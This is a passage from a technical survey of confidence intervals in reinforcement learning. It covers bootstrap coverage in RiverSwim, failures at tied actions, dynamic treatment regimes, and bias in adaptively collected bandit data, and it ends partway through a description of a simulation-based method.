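Many learning agents explore less as they become more confident. Suppose an agent tries some action on a fixed schedule, whatever state it is in, and the i-th gap between tries is √i steps long. It makes about 13,000 tries in the first million steps, or 1.3% of the total. After a billion steps, it has made about 1.3 million tries, but their share has fallen to 0.13%. The schedule is compatible with regular returns, but it rules out positive shares because the share approaches zero.

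The estimated transition probabilities for this action still become more precise, and their errors still become normal when scaled by the square root of the number of tries. The 2025 theorem covers this case because it scales the errors for each state and action separately and doesn't require positive shares. A value function combines the errors for all states and actions, so the bootstrap theorem requires a single scale, the square root of n. On that scale, the variance for an action with a vanishing share is infinite.

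If exploration declines faster, even the separate scales fail. An agent that takes an action with probability 1/i² at step i takes it fewer than two times on average, even if it runs forever. Su and colleagues proved that when such probabilities have a finite sum, there are environments in which no estimator's error shrinks at any rate. With probability 1/i, the agent never stops exploring, but it takes the action only about 14 times in a million steps. Neither their positive result nor their negative one covers this case, which falls in what they call a "grey area" between the two.

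An agent can also fail the condition on shares without giving up any action, if its preferences never settle and the shares keep drifting.

### Coverage in RiverSwim

Su and colleagues tested the bootstrap in a version of RiverSwim, the swimming task from the UCLS experiments, with six states in a row. Swimming left, with the current, in state 1 earns a reward of 1. Swimming right, against the current, in state 6 earns 10, and every other move earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.95. The behaviour policy swims right 80% of the time but rarely reaches state 6 because of the current.

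The study evaluated three target policies, which swim right with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the last is also the behaviour policy. Each episode had 50 steps, and each interval used 1,000 replicates. Each experiment had 1,000 repetitions, so a measured coverage near 90% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

The study reported coverage for the values of all six states and for three state-action pairs. The table gives the lowest and highest of these nine results for nominal 90% intervals. Both bootstraps use percentile intervals.

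| Target policy | Transitions (episodes) | Simulated data | Resampled episodes | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly left | 50 (1) | 22–72% | 0% | 14–79% |
| Mostly left | 100 (2) | 50–87% | 37–50% | 28–89% |
| Mostly left | 500 (10) | 86–92% | 83–90% | 82–91% |
| Mostly left | 1,000 (20) | 89–92% | 87–90% | 89–90% |
| Mostly right | 50 (1) | 6–43% | 0% | 31–39% |
| Mostly right | 100 (2) | 22–66% | 10–49% | 52–63% |
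| Mostly right | 500 (10) | 91–94% | 84–87% | 86–89% |
| Mostly right | 1,000 (20) | 89–93% | 85–89% | 87–89% |

With 500 transitions or more, the coverage of the simulated-data intervals was close to the nominal level almost everywhere. Nominal 50% intervals had coverage between 48% and 55% for all three policies at these sizes, so the middle of the bootstrap distribution was about right, as well as its tails. None of the methods was reliable with 50 transitions.

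Coverage was lowest mostly for states the agent rarely visits and actions it rarely takes. When the target policy was to mostly swim right and there were 50 transitions, coverage was 42% for the value of state 1, 21% for state 6, and 6% for swimming left in state 6. The behaviour policy rarely reaches state 6 and swims left on only a fifth of its visits there.

In the smallest samples, coverage was often worse for the behaviour policy's own value than for the value of a policy that mostly swims the other way. This is probably because the behaviour policy, which mostly swims right, earns much of its reward in state 6. If the data include no visit to state 6, the estimated model gives no chance of reaching it, so no simulated dataset reaches it either. The interval then does not account for the large reward there.

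The measured coverage fits this explanation. At the 95% level, coverage for states 1 to 5 was 43% with one episode. If 43% is the chance that an episode gets far enough upstream, at least one of two episodes does so with probability 1 − 0.57² = 67.5%, and measured coverage with two episodes was 67%. With ten episodes, the probability is over 99%, and coverage was 96% to 97%. Raising the nominal level barely helps when the data lack these visits. With one episode, going from 90% to 95% increased coverage for state 1 only from 42% to 43%.

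Su and colleagues' rule for missing data can also give misleading results. If an episode ends just as the agent first arrives in state 6, the data include a transition into that state but none from it. The simulation then keeps the agent there whatever it does. Under the mostly-right policy, state 6 would be worth 0.8 × 10/(1 − 0.95) = 160, because the current could never carry the agent away from the reward.

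### Comparison with the other intervals

With one episode, the interval from resampled episodes has zero width, and its coverage was zero in every test. Two episodes allow only three different resamples: the first episode twice, the second twice, or one of each. The interval then runs from the lowest of the three estimates to the highest at both the 90% and 95% nominal levels, so coverage was the same at both. For the value of state 1 under the mostly-left policy, coverage was 50%.

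The simulated data do better with few episodes because they can recombine transitions. If the agent sometimes moved from state 3 to state 4 and sometimes fell back to state 2, a simulated episode can make these transitions in a different order or a different number of times.

The bootstrap's advantage over the normal approximation is smaller than Su and colleagues suggest. They write that their method substantially outperforms both alternatives for all three target policies. But for the mostly-left policy with 50 or 100 transitions, the normal interval contained the values of states 1 to 4 more often than the bootstrap interval did. With 500 transitions, the two methods had almost the same coverage for these states, and the bootstrap's advantage was mainly in state 6, where it had 87% coverage against 82%. For the mostly-right policy, the bootstrap's coverage was higher by about 3 to 8 percentage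 points. By 1,000 transitions, most differences were small. Su and colleagues do not report the widths of the intervals, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from wider intervals.

The study recommends the percentile interval over the reflected one, but which has better coverage also depends on the policy. With 1,000 transitions and the mostly-right policy, percentile intervals had 89% to 93% coverage and reflected intervals had 86% to 88%. With 100 transitions and the mostly-left policy, reflected intervals had better coverage for all nine quantities. The percentile interval probably does better in the first case because a record with few visits upstream gives a low estimate and a bootstrap distribution with a long upper tail. The true value then tends to lie on the side of the long tail, where the percentile interval extends further.

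### Known rewards and other limits

The simulated datasets vary only in their states and actions. This is enough when the reward function is known, as it was in these experiments. Su and colleagues say the bootstrap remains valid with estimated rewards as long as the estimates converge to the true means. Convergence alone is not enough if every replicate uses the same estimated rewards, because the errors in those rewards shrink no faster than the errors in the transition probabilities.

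In the robot's case, after 100 searches on a full battery, error in the estimated transition probabilities gives V(full) a standard error of 0.20. The number of cans per search has a variance of 2, and estimating its mean from the same searches adds an independent standard error of 0.24. The combined standard error is 0.31. A nominal 95% interval that accounts only for error in the transition probabilities would have about 80% coverage, however many searches the robot made. Simulating rewards along with next states would fix this, and the variance formula of Zhu and colleagues includes a term for the rewards.

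Like resampling transitions, the method depends on the state being complete. The simulation draws each outcome separately, so it loses the effect of any unobserved influence shared across an episode, such as a busy or quiet day. With continuous states, the model can't be estimated by counting, and fitting one instead brings back the errors that Hanna and colleagues found in CliffWorld.

The experiments test only a small part of what the theory covers. The behaviour policy never changed during a test, so there is no evidence yet on how much data the method needs when that policy depends on history. For fixed target policies, the only single-run tests had 50 steps, although the method has its clearest advantage over resampling episodes in long single runs. Su and colleagues also leave open whether the bootstrap is consistent when the number of episodes is fixed at two or more and the episodes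 grow longer, as with a small fleet of robots that run continuously.

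## The value of the best policy when actions tie

The simulated datasets in the RiverSwim study can also give an interval for the value of the best policy. The analyst computes the best policy for each one and takes quantiles of the resulting values. This is riskier than evaluating a fixed policy, because the value of the best policy contains a maximum over actions, which is not differentiable where two actions are equally good.

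Suppose one action is worth 4 and another is worth x. The better of the two is worth 4 if x is below 4, and x otherwise. If x is exactly 4, overestimating it by 0.1 raises the maximum by 0.1, but underestimating it by 0.1 leaves the maximum unchanged. Errors in the two directions therefore don't cancel, and Efron's argument for the bootstrap doesn't apply here, because it assumes that small changes in the data have proportional effects.

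### Two equally good corridors

Suppose the can-collecting robot can search corridor A or corridor B, and each has a true value of 4. The robot estimates the two values from separate records, each with a standard error of 0.2. The estimates are 4.1 for A and 4.3 for B, so the estimated value of the best policy is 4.3.

Neither estimate is unusual. A 95% interval runs from 3.7 to 4.5 for A alone and from 3.9 to 4.7 for B alone. But the percentile interval for the better corridor runs from 4.01 to 4.70, which excludes the true value.

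The bootstrap interval misses the true value because taking the maximum adds upward bias twice. When two actions are equally good, the larger of their estimated values is on average 0.56 standard errors too high. Each resample then adds new noise to both estimates and again takes the larger one, so the resampled maxima are on average 0.80 standard errors above the true value.

More data do not help, because the typical gap between the two estimates shrinks as fast as their standard errors. With a hundred times as many records, both are a tenth as large. The bootstrap is therefore inconsistent at a tie.

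### How coverage falls with the number of tied actions

Suppose k actions tie, with independent estimates, equal standard errors and samples large enough for the errors to be normal. For each action, the share of resampled estimates below the true value is close to 0 if the original estimate was much too high and close to 1 if it was much too low. Over repeated experiments, this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

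A resampled maximum lies below the true value only if all k resampled estimates do. The share of resampled maxima below the true value is therefore the product of the k actions' shares, which are independent and uniform. When this product is less than 0.025, the lower end of a 95% percentile interval is above the true value. In the example, the shares are 0.31 for A and 0.07 for B, so their product is 0.02 and the interval misses the true value.

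For two actions, the product is certain to be below 0.025 if the first share is, which has probability 0.025. If the first share is some larger number u, the second has to be below 0.025/u. Averaging this over u from 0.025 to 1 adds 0.025 × ln 40. Each further action adds one more term of the same series, so the probability that the lower end is too high is

0.025 × [1 + ln 40 + (ln 40)²/2! + … + (ln 40)^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

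| Tied actions | Lower end too high | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 95% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 88% |
| 3 | 28.7% | 71% |
| 4 | 49.6% | 50% |
| 5 | 68.9% | 31% |

When two or more actions tie, the interval's upper end is almost never below the true value, so an interval that misses the true value nearly always overstates how good the best policy is. A reflected interval subtracts some of the bias instead of adding to it, and with two tied actions it covers the true value about 94% of the time.

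The percentile interval fails this badly only when the actions are tied or nearly tied. If the second action is worse by one standard error, the lower end is too high in only about 4% of experiments, and coverage returns to about 95%. As data accumulate, any fixed gap comes to equal many standard errors. In a small study, though, a real difference between two actions may be much smaller than the standard error.

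### Treatment rules in clinical trials

Statisticians first studied this problem in medicine, where doctors often choose a second treatment after seeing how a patient responds to the first. Chakraborty and Moodie (2013), in *Inference and Non-regularity*, credit James Robins with first considering it, in 2004.

*Statistical Inference in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Laber, Lizotte and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of a trial with children who had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers randomly assigned each child to start on either a low dose of medication or low-intensity behavioural therapy. If a child did not respond well enough, they chose at random between intensifying that treatment and adding the other one.

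To find the best rule from such data, analysts often use a method they call Q-learning, which works backwards by regression like fitted Q-evaluation.

1. Regress the final outcome on the patient's history and second treatment.
2. For every patient, predict the outcome under whichever second treatment looks better.
3. Regress these predictions on the patient's initial condition and first treatment.

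The maximum in step 2 has a corner where the second treatments work equally well for a patient. Laber and colleagues point out that treatment effects are usually small compared with the noise in clinical trials, so near-ties are common. The problem affects the coefficients from step 3, which are used to choose the first treatment. The coefficients from step 1 are ordinary regression coefficients, and the usual intervals work for them.

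### Shrinking small differences

One remedy is to reduce the bias before bootstrapping. The mean outcome under the better of two treatments equals the average of the two means plus half the absolute difference between them. When the treatments are equally good, noise makes the estimate of that absolute difference too large. In a 2010 paper, Bibhas Chakraborty, Susan Murphy and Victor Strecher therefore shrank the estimate by soft-thresholding. If the estimated difference is D and its standard error is s, they multiply |D| by 1 − 3s²/D², or by 0 if that is negative. Differences below about 1.7 standard errors then count as zero.

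At an exact tie, shrinking the estimated difference makes the bias about 13 times smaller. But it also shrinks real differences, so a true difference of two standard errors is estimated on average as only about 0.9. This bias of −1.1 standard errors is larger in size than the +0.8 that the method was designed to remove at a tie. Laber and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, and showed that with a larger sample the problem remains but occurs at smaller differences.

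### Resampling fewer patients

The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws only m of the n observations for each resample. Suppose each corridor has 10,000 records, and each resample draws 100 of them. The resampled estimates then have ten times the standard error of the original ones. A gap of one standard error between the original estimates is only a tenth of a standard error for the resampled ones, so resampling behaves as if the two corridors were nearly tied. The analyst divides the resampled errors by ten to return to the original scale, then forms a reflected interval.

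For the method to be consistent, m has to grow with n while m/n shrinks to zero, as *Using Machine Learning to Improve Control for Confounding* (2025) explains. That leaves a lot of freedom in choosing m. Chakraborty, Laber and Zhao (2013), in *Inference for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, developed a version for treatment rules that adapts m to the data. The formula, which Gabrielle Simoneau gives in the documentation for the statistical software DTRreg, is

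m = n^[(1 + α(1 − p))/(1 + α)],

where p measures how common ties are among the patients and α is a positive setting. If there are no ties, p = 0 and m = n, which is the ordinary bootstrap. With 150 patients and α = 0.1, m falls to 119 if p is one half and to 95 if p is 1. A double bootstrap, which resamples each resample, chooses α by checking which value gives the right coverage when the original estimate plays the role of the truth.

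Drawing 95 of 150 patients shrinks a gap by only a fifth relative to the noise. At such sample sizes, the argument about ties that look exact hardly applies, and the method probably works mostly by widening the intervals.

Drawing far fewer observations causes the opposite problem, because it also hides real differences. Suppose corridor A is truly better by three of the original standard errors, and each resample draws 100 of 10,000 records. The corridors still look nearly tied in the resamples, so the interval corrects for a bias that is no longer there, and its coverage is only about 85%.

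### Bounding the error at a tie

No method can consistently estimate the error distribution near a tie, because one cannot tell from the data whether the actions' values are equal or differ by one standard error. Laber and colleagues instead use bounds on the error that hold whatever the difference is.

The error in the estimated maximum lies between the smaller and the larger of the two corridors' own errors, whichever corridor is better and by however much. The smaller and larger errors do not depend on the true gap between the corridors, so the bootstrap can estimate their distributions. The interval runs from the estimate minus the 97.5% quantile of the larger error to the estimate minus the 2.5% quantile of the smaller error.

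With two independent estimates, the interval extends 2.24 standard errors to either side, making it 14% wider than the single-action interval, which extends 1.96. Its coverage at a tie is 97.5%. With five tied actions, it extends 2.57 standard errors and still has 97.5% coverage, compared with 31% for the percentile interval.

To limit this extra width, Laber and colleagues first test, for each patient, whether the second treatments have clearly different effects. They apply the bounds only to patients without a clear difference. In large samples, the resulting adaptive interval has at least nominal coverage, and exactly nominal coverage if nearly every patient has a clearly better second treatment.

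The result depends on how strict the test is. Laber and colleagues tried both a fixed threshold and one that they chose with a double bootstrap. They compared the methods on nine simulated trials with 150 patients each, using 1,000 datasets per trial. The table shows the range of results across the nine trials for nominal 95% intervals for the effect of the first treatment, when there were two options for the second:

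| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 92.5–93.9% | 0.39–0.46 |
| Soft-thresholding | 75.9–95.2% | 0.34–0.48 |
| m-out-of-n bootstrap | 94.5–96.6% | 0.44–0.49 |
| Adaptive interval, tuned threshold | 94.3–97.1% | 0.44–0.48 |
| Adaptive interval, fixed threshold | 95.0–98.9% | 0.47–0.49 |

The ordinary bootstrap was only slightly off, probably in part because the effect of the first treatment is a difference between two groups of patients, so an upward bias shared by both groups cancels. The bias does not cancel in the intercept, the regression's baseline outcome, for which the ordinary bootstrap's coverage fell as low as 89%. The ordinary bootstrap's coverage for the effect of the first treatment also fell to 89% in one trial with three options for the second treatment.

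Soft-thresholding did worst when some patients had moderate treatment effects, as expected from the bias calculation. In one trial, its coverage for the intercept was 62%, even though no patients had tied treatments.

The adaptive interval with a tuned threshold was only a little wider than the ordinary interval, by 15% where the second treatment had no effect on anyone and by 5% where nearly everyone had a clearly better option. Robins had proposed a different safe interval, the union of the intervals computed for every plausible value of the second treatment's effect. It was 1.46 to 2.07 times as wide as the tuned adaptive interval.

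These methods were developed for two or three stages of treatment. The revised account of the work, *Dynamic treatment regimes* (2014), presents the two-stage case. In a discounted problem with no fixed end, the value of the best policy involves a maximum at every step, so a tie in one state also affects the values of all states that lead to it.

### The best policy in RiverSwim

The consistency theorem of Su and colleagues for the best policy's value excludes ties by requiring one action in every state to have a higher Q-value than all the others. With finitely many states and actions, the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions is then positive. Once the estimation errors are small compared with that gap, the estimated best policy is almost always the true one, and the problem is the same as for a fixed policy.

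RiverSwim satisfies this condition only narrowly. In state 1, the agent can stay put by swimming left and collect a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. With the usual transition probabilities, swimming right towards the large reward is worth about 20.5.

The table shows coverage for nominal 95% intervals with 1,000 transitions. The percentile and reflected intervals come from the same simulated datasets.

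| State | Steps per episode | Percentile | Reflected | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 38% | 39% |
| 1 | 50 | 94% | 47% | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 94% | 50% | 52% |
| 6 | 10 | 69% | 50% | 60% |
| 6 | 50 | 95% | 90% | 93% |
| 6 | 100 | 95% | 91% | 93% |

The near-tie probably explains the results for state 1. In many datasets, swimming right appears to be worth less than 20, so the estimated best policy is to stay in state 1. Its estimated value is exactly 20, because the rewards are known and the current never moves the agent out of that state. The normal approximation then gives an interval of zero width at 20, which misses the true value. The reflected interval also misses it, because no simulated dataset can give a value below 20. The lower quantile is therefore 20, and the upper end of the reflected interval is 2 × 20 − 20 = 20. The percentile interval extends above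 20, because swimming right looks better in some of the simulated datasets.

This success does not mean that percentile intervals are safe at ties in general. In state 1, only one estimate is uncertain because the alternative has a known value. At an exact tie in large samples, a percentile interval has 97.5% coverage when one action's value is known, but 88% when both are uncertain. The reflected interval does better in the second case.

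Short episodes cause a separate problem. With episodes of ten steps, the percentile interval's coverage for state 1 was 12% with five episodes, 24% with ten, 75% with 50 and 90% with 100. If each episode had a 2.5% chance of getting far enough upstream to reach the large reward, the chance of at least one doing so would be 12%, 22%, 72% and 92%. The close match suggests that these intervals fail mainly because the data contain no visits to the large reward, as in the tests with fixed policies. Su and colleagues also attribute the low coverage to the near-tie, but coverage was worse for state 6, which has no near-tie.

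### Q-learning with a constant step size

Q-learning usually means an algorithm that updates its estimates one step at a time, using a learning target that takes a maximum over next actions. Panda, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Online Statistical Inference of constant Sample-averaged Q-Learning*, construct confidence intervals for a version that uses a simulator. At every step, this version draws B rewards and next states for each state-action pair, averages the resulting learning targets, and updates its estimates with a constant step size.

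The intervals come from random scaling instead of the bootstrap. This method divides the error by a measure of the size of the running sums of the estimates' deviations from their overall average. The unknown variance cancels, and the ratio has a known distribution in the limit. The method needs only one run of the agent and no reweighted copies.

With a constant step size, the estimates keep fluctuating around a long-run mean, and the paper's central limit theorem concerns that mean. Because the fluctuations carry the estimates back and forth across the corner, their average can still become normal when actions tie, but the tie shifts the long-run mean away from the true Q-function. The paper bounds this bias by a multiple of the square root of the step size, but then states its interval for the true Q-function as if the bias vanished with more steps. Because the bias remains, an interval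 that keeps narrowing will eventually exclude the true value.

The bias can be large compared with the intervals. In the paper's grid-world test, rewards had a noise standard deviation of 2 and the step size was 0.1. With B = 1, which is ordinary Q-learning, that noise alone makes each estimate fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.46. If two actions tied and their estimates fluctuated independently, the larger estimate would be 0.26 too high on average. The intervals in this test were 0.21 wide after 10,000 steps.

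The measured coverage does not show such a failure. For ordinary Q-learning, coverage of the true Q-values fell from 99% after 2,000 steps to 96% after 10,000, and for the averaged version it stayed at 99%. But the paper reports coverage only for the grid as a whole, which could hide a failure in a few states with ties.

In a second test, the algorithm matched supplies to demands. Coverage was 99.9% for both versions, so the intervals were wider than they needed to be. After 2,000 steps, they were 114 wide for ordinary Q-learning and 19 wide for the averaged version with B = 5. The averaged version had used five times as many simulated transitions by then. But after 500 steps, when it had used about as many transitions as ordinary Q-learning used in 2,000 steps, its intervals were 50 wide, still less than half the width of ordinary Q-learning's.

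### A control problem without corners

The difficulty comes from choosing among separate actions, and it disappears in some problems where actions vary continuously. In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus noise. The penalty grows with the square of the state's distance from zero and the square of the action.

Take a single step with state x and action u. The next state is ax + bu plus noise, and the cost is the square of the next state plus u². The expected cost is a parabola in u, so it has exactly one lowest point, at u = −Kx with

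K = ab/(1 + b²).

For a = b = 1, K is 0.5. If a is 0.1 higher, K is 0.55, and if a is 0.1 lower, K is 0.45. Errors in the two directions have equal and opposite effects, so a bootstrap that works for the estimated dynamics can also work for the best controller. The cost is even less sensitive than K. For x = 1, using K = 0.55 instead of the best value of 0.5 raises the expected cost, excluding noise, from 0.5 to only 0.505.

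*Toward Optimal Statistical Inference in Noisy Linear Quadratic Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding formula for several steps and many dimensions, which stays smooth as long as every action has a cost. Pan, Lu and colleagues learn the controller by gradient descent and run copies with random weights alongside it, much as Ramprasad and colleagues did for TD learning. They state that this bootstrap is consistent both when the dynamics are known and when the learner can observe only the costs.

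Their results for known dynamics also have a flaw unrelated to corners. In the one-step example, the gradient computed from a sampled state x is 2(2K − 1)x². At the best controller, K = 0.5, this is zero for every x, so the gradient has no noise. The noise also vanishes there in the general formula, so the variance in their central limit theorem is zero. Their finite-sample guarantee, an error of order n^(−1/4), requires this noise to have positive variance in every direction, so its conditions cannot hold. When the learner observes only costs, the gradient estimates stay noisy, but the finite-sample guarantee doesn't cover that case.

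The main coverage tests also used known dynamics, for which the formula gives the best controller exactly. With 20 sampled trajectories and normal noise, nominal 95% percentile-type intervals had 94% to 98% coverage when the weights came from an exponential distribution, and 85% to 94% when they came from a normal distribution. Pan and colleagues took the absolute value of any negative normal weight, which raises the mean weight from 1 to 1.17 and lowers the variance from 1 to 0.64, so the copies vary too little. This is a likelier cause of the lower coverage than their own suggestion, that it may come from requiring positive weights, because exponential weights are positive too.

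## Rewards collected by a bandit algorithm that adapts to them

Ties between actions can also distort intervals for plain averages, which involve no maximum, when the agent uses past rewards to choose its next action. The simplest setting for studying this is a bandit, whose actions are called arms. Because a bandit has only one state, an arm's Q-value is its mean reward, and estimating it requires no TD learning, features or transition model.

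### Searching the better-looking corridor again

Suppose the can-collecting robot searches corridors A and B n times each, then makes n more searches of the one with the higher average. The number of cans per search has the same mean and the same standard deviation σ in both corridors.

After the first round, the leader's average is typically 0.56σ/√n too high, and the other average is too low by the same amount. The second round halves the leader's expected error to 0.28σ/√n, because half of its data are now new. The other corridor gets no new data, so its expected error stays at −0.56σ/√n. Each corridor leads half the time, so the final average for either one has a bias of

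½ × 0.28σ/√n − ½ × 0.56σ/√n = −0.14σ/√n.

With more searches, the bias shrinks only as fast as the standard error, so it remains the same fraction of the interval's width. Resampling each corridor's rewards does not reveal the bias, because each resample keeps the number of searches fixed, whereas in a real repetition a corridor with bad early luck would get fewer searches. The resampled averages centre on the observed average, so the bootstrap estimate of the bias is zero and a reflected interval does not correct for it.

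A nominal 95% interval should miss on each side 2.5% of the time. In large samples, the misses here are distributed as follows:

| Corridor | Interval lies below the true mean | Interval lies above the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fell behind after the first round | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Led after the first round | 0.5% | 4.5% |

Total coverage is still 95%, but only because this example is symmetric. The interval for the abandoned corridor is almost never too optimistic, and it is too pessimistic at twice the nominal rate.

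Repeated decisions reduce coverage further. Suppose the robot already knows the value of corridor B, which equals that of A. It checks A's average after every 100 searches, up to ten times, and gives up on A as soon as the average is more than 1.96 standard errors below B's value. Whenever it gives up, the interval for A excludes the true value, and the robot collects no more data from A that could correct it. Overall coverage is about 88% with ten checks and below 80% with a hundred. If the checks went on forever, the robot would eventually give up with probability 1.

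### Why the bias is usually negative

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that sample means are biased downwards or unbiased if the agent's choices meet two conditions. First, if the agent would choose an arm with a given average, it must also choose that arm when the average is higher and everything else is the same. Second, when it does not choose an arm, that arm's rewards must not influence which of the others it picks. With two arms, the first condition is enough. Several common bandit algorithms meet both conditions, including some that use upper confidence bounds.

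Later pulls correct averages that are too high by chance more often than those that are too low, as with the robot that gave up on a corridor after two empty trips. The bias is zero only if an arm's own rewards don't affect how often the agent pulls it.

Nie and colleagues give exact formulas for a small case. Two arms pay 1 with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂ and otherwise pay 0. The agent pulls each once and then pulls the better one again, choosing the first arm if they are equal. The bias of the first arm's average is

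−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂.

If both probabilities are one half, the expected value of the average is 0.4375 instead of 0.5. The factor μ₂ appears because the first arm misses its extra pull only when the second arm gives a reward.

In simulations with three arms and 500 pulls, the bias in the best arm's estimate soon disappeared under an algorithm that used upper confidence bounds. The bias levelled off under an algorithm that always pulled the arm with the highest average, because that algorithm sometimes permanently stops pulling the best arm. Estimates for the worse arms could stay biased under both. This matters when such data are used to learn about all the arms, for example to find out how much a rejected treatment helps.

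### Estimates that never become normal

Subtracting an estimate of the bias would not fix the shape of the error distribution, which is a separate problem. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) studies agents that choose actions for many people at once and then update their policy, as a health app does when it messages all its users. The analysis keeps the number of batches fixed and lets the number of people per batch grow.

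They studied the difference between two arms' averages under three common algorithms, Thompson sampling, upper confidence bounds, and ε-greedy, which usually pulls the arm with the highest average but sometimes picks at random. Each algorithm had to keep every arm's probability of being chosen above a fixed minimum. The error of the estimated difference becomes normal in large samples if one arm is better, but not if the arms are equally good, however many people each batch contains.

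The two-round robot shows why. For any n, corridor A ends up with either one third or two thirds of the searches, each with probability ½. The error distribution is therefore a mixture of two distributions with different spreads. Neither is normal, because the robot's choice depended on the errors.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 25 batches of 100 pulls with two equal arms and found visibly non-normal errors. In a second simulation, they used Thompson sampling and kept the probability of choosing each arm between 5% and 95%. The 95% intervals based on the normal distribution had less than 95% coverage.

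The normal approximation can be poor even without an exact tie, which is rare in practice. At any sample size, some real differences between arms are too small for the agent to have settled on the better one, and the approximation can then be poor even though it would be correct in the limit. Statisticians call this non-uniform convergence, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the bootstrap also needs uniform convergence to be valid.

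They estimate the difference separately in each batch. The agent fixes its probabilities before a batch begins, so its choices within the batch do not depend on that batch's rewards, and the estimate is close to normal when the batch is large. Dividing each batch's error by its own standard error gives quantities that are independent and normal in the limit, so they can be combined. This works whether or not the arms tie, and even if all rewards rise or fall together between batches. But each batch must contain both arms, so the robot's second round, which contains only one, would add nothing to the comparison.

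### Predictable numbers of pulls

Ordinary intervals work again if the number of pulls of each arm becomes predictable. Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei introduced this condition, called stability, in 1982, and Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025) state it for bandits in *Stable Thompson Sampling*. An algorithm is stable if every arm has a non-random number n* that grows without limit, such that the arm's number of pulls divided by n* approaches 1.

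Su and colleagues' argument about sealed envelopes, which they made for transition probabilities, then also holds for rewards. If n* is 1,000 and the agent pulls an arm 1,003 times, the arm's average reward is nearly the average of its first 1,000 rewards. Those 1,000 are independent draws, so the usual standard error applies.

Standard Thompson sampling is stable when there is a single best arm. Halder and colleagues ran it 10,000 times with 10,000 pulls per run. When one arm was better by one standard deviation of the reward, the number of pulls of the worse arm was close to the theoretical value of 2 ln 10,000, or about 18. When the arms were equal, the first arm's share of the pulls was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 across the runs.

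Their remedy is to multiply the variance of the posterior distribution by a factor γ that grows slowly with the length of the run. Early luck makes the averages of two equally good arms differ by an amount similar to their standard errors. If the draws from the posterior vary much more than that, the difference hardly affects the choice, and each arm gets close to half the pulls. If one arm is clearly better, the algorithm still comes to favor it as data accumulate. Some algorithms based on upper confidence bounds are stable for a similar reason, because the bonus they add to each average is larger than its likely error.

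The drawback is higher regret, the reward that the agent loses by not always pulling the best arm. The proven upper bound on regret is up to γ times that of standard Thompson sampling. In the main simulation, four arms had means of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and γ was 9.7 for a run of 10,000 pulls. For these values, the large-sample formulas give about 180 pulls of the worst arm instead of 18, and about 720 of the second worst instead of 74. Expected regret rises from about 55 to about 540, out of a possible reward of 10,000. In return, ordinary intervals had close to nominal coverage for all four arms.

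The theorem allows at most two arms to tie for best, though Halder and colleagues credit Shunxing Yan and Han Zhong with a general result in 2026. It also requires γ to become small compared with √ln T, where T is the number of pulls. The γ in the simulation is about three times √ln T and would fall below it only in astronomically long runs, so the theorem does not explain the good coverage.

### Algorithms that settle in different places

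A contextual bandit algorithm observes some features, called the context, before each choice. Guo and Xu (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, found that some such algorithms fail to converge when their reward model is wrong, even if one arm is clearly better.

In the example, the context x is −4 or 1 with equal probability. The first arm has a mean reward of 1/2 in both contexts, and the second has a mean of 1/12. The algorithm, LinUCB, fits a model in which an arm's reward is a slope θ times x, without a constant term, and picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. Random choices are mixed in so that each arm always has at least a 1% chance of being picked.

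No slope can represent a constant reward, so the fitted slope depends on where the agent pulled the arm. If nearly all pulls came at x = 1, the slope is positive, and if nearly all came at x = −4, it is negative. Leaving aside the bonus for uncertainty, this gives two states that maintain themselves:

| State | Arm preferred at x = −4 | Arm preferred at x = 1 | Slope of first arm | Slope of second arm |
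|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Second | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| 2 | Second | First | 0.41 | −0.02 |

In the first state, the first arm has the lower slope, so the model predicts a higher reward for it than for the second arm at x = −4 and a lower one at x = 1. The agent therefore keeps pulling each arm in the context that produced its slope. The same happens in the second state with the arms swapped. In both states, the agent chooses the worse arm about half the time.

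Over 2,500 runs of 10,000 steps each, the fitted slopes formed two clusters, and early chance events determined which one a run ended in. Guo and Xu then estimated the best-fitting slope for evenly mixed contexts, weighting each observation by the inverse of its selection probability. The estimate was consistent, but it was not normally distributed because its variance depended on the state. For the first arm, reward noise contributes about 14 times as much variance in the second state as in the first.

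They prove that their weighted estimator becomes normal if the selection probabilities settle, and show two ways to make them settle. One is to ignore the context, which works when a single arm is best on average. The other is to let the probabilities change gradually with the predicted rewards instead of jumping to the arm with the highest prediction.

*Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (Leiner, Dunn and Ramdas, 2026) covers bandit algorithms whose policies never converge. The method estimates the variance at each step and uses it to put all observations on the same scale. It defines the target under a fixed evaluation policy because the best fit of a wrong model depends on which actions are taken. For example, if the mean reward of a dose a is 6a², the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 3 when doses are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and 9.6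 when they are spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.

### Rerunning the experiment in a simulator

Many datasets come from algorithms that were not designed to be stable. If the analyst has the algorithm's code, the closest counterpart to the bootstrap is to rerun the whole algorithm in a simulated environment. The simulated agent then adapts to the rewards it happens to receive, as the real one did, so the reruns reproduce the bias and the unusual shape of the errors. In the RiverSwim study, by contrast, the simulated agent followed only the real agent's average behaviour.

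In 1999, William Rosenberger and Feifang Hu proposed a bootstrap of this kind for clinical trials with yes-or-no outcomes. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Cho, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) extended the idea to many arms and other kinds of rewards. It gives a confidence interval for the mean of one arm or the difference between the means of two. For the first arm, the method works as follows.

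1. Propose a value for the first arm's true mean.
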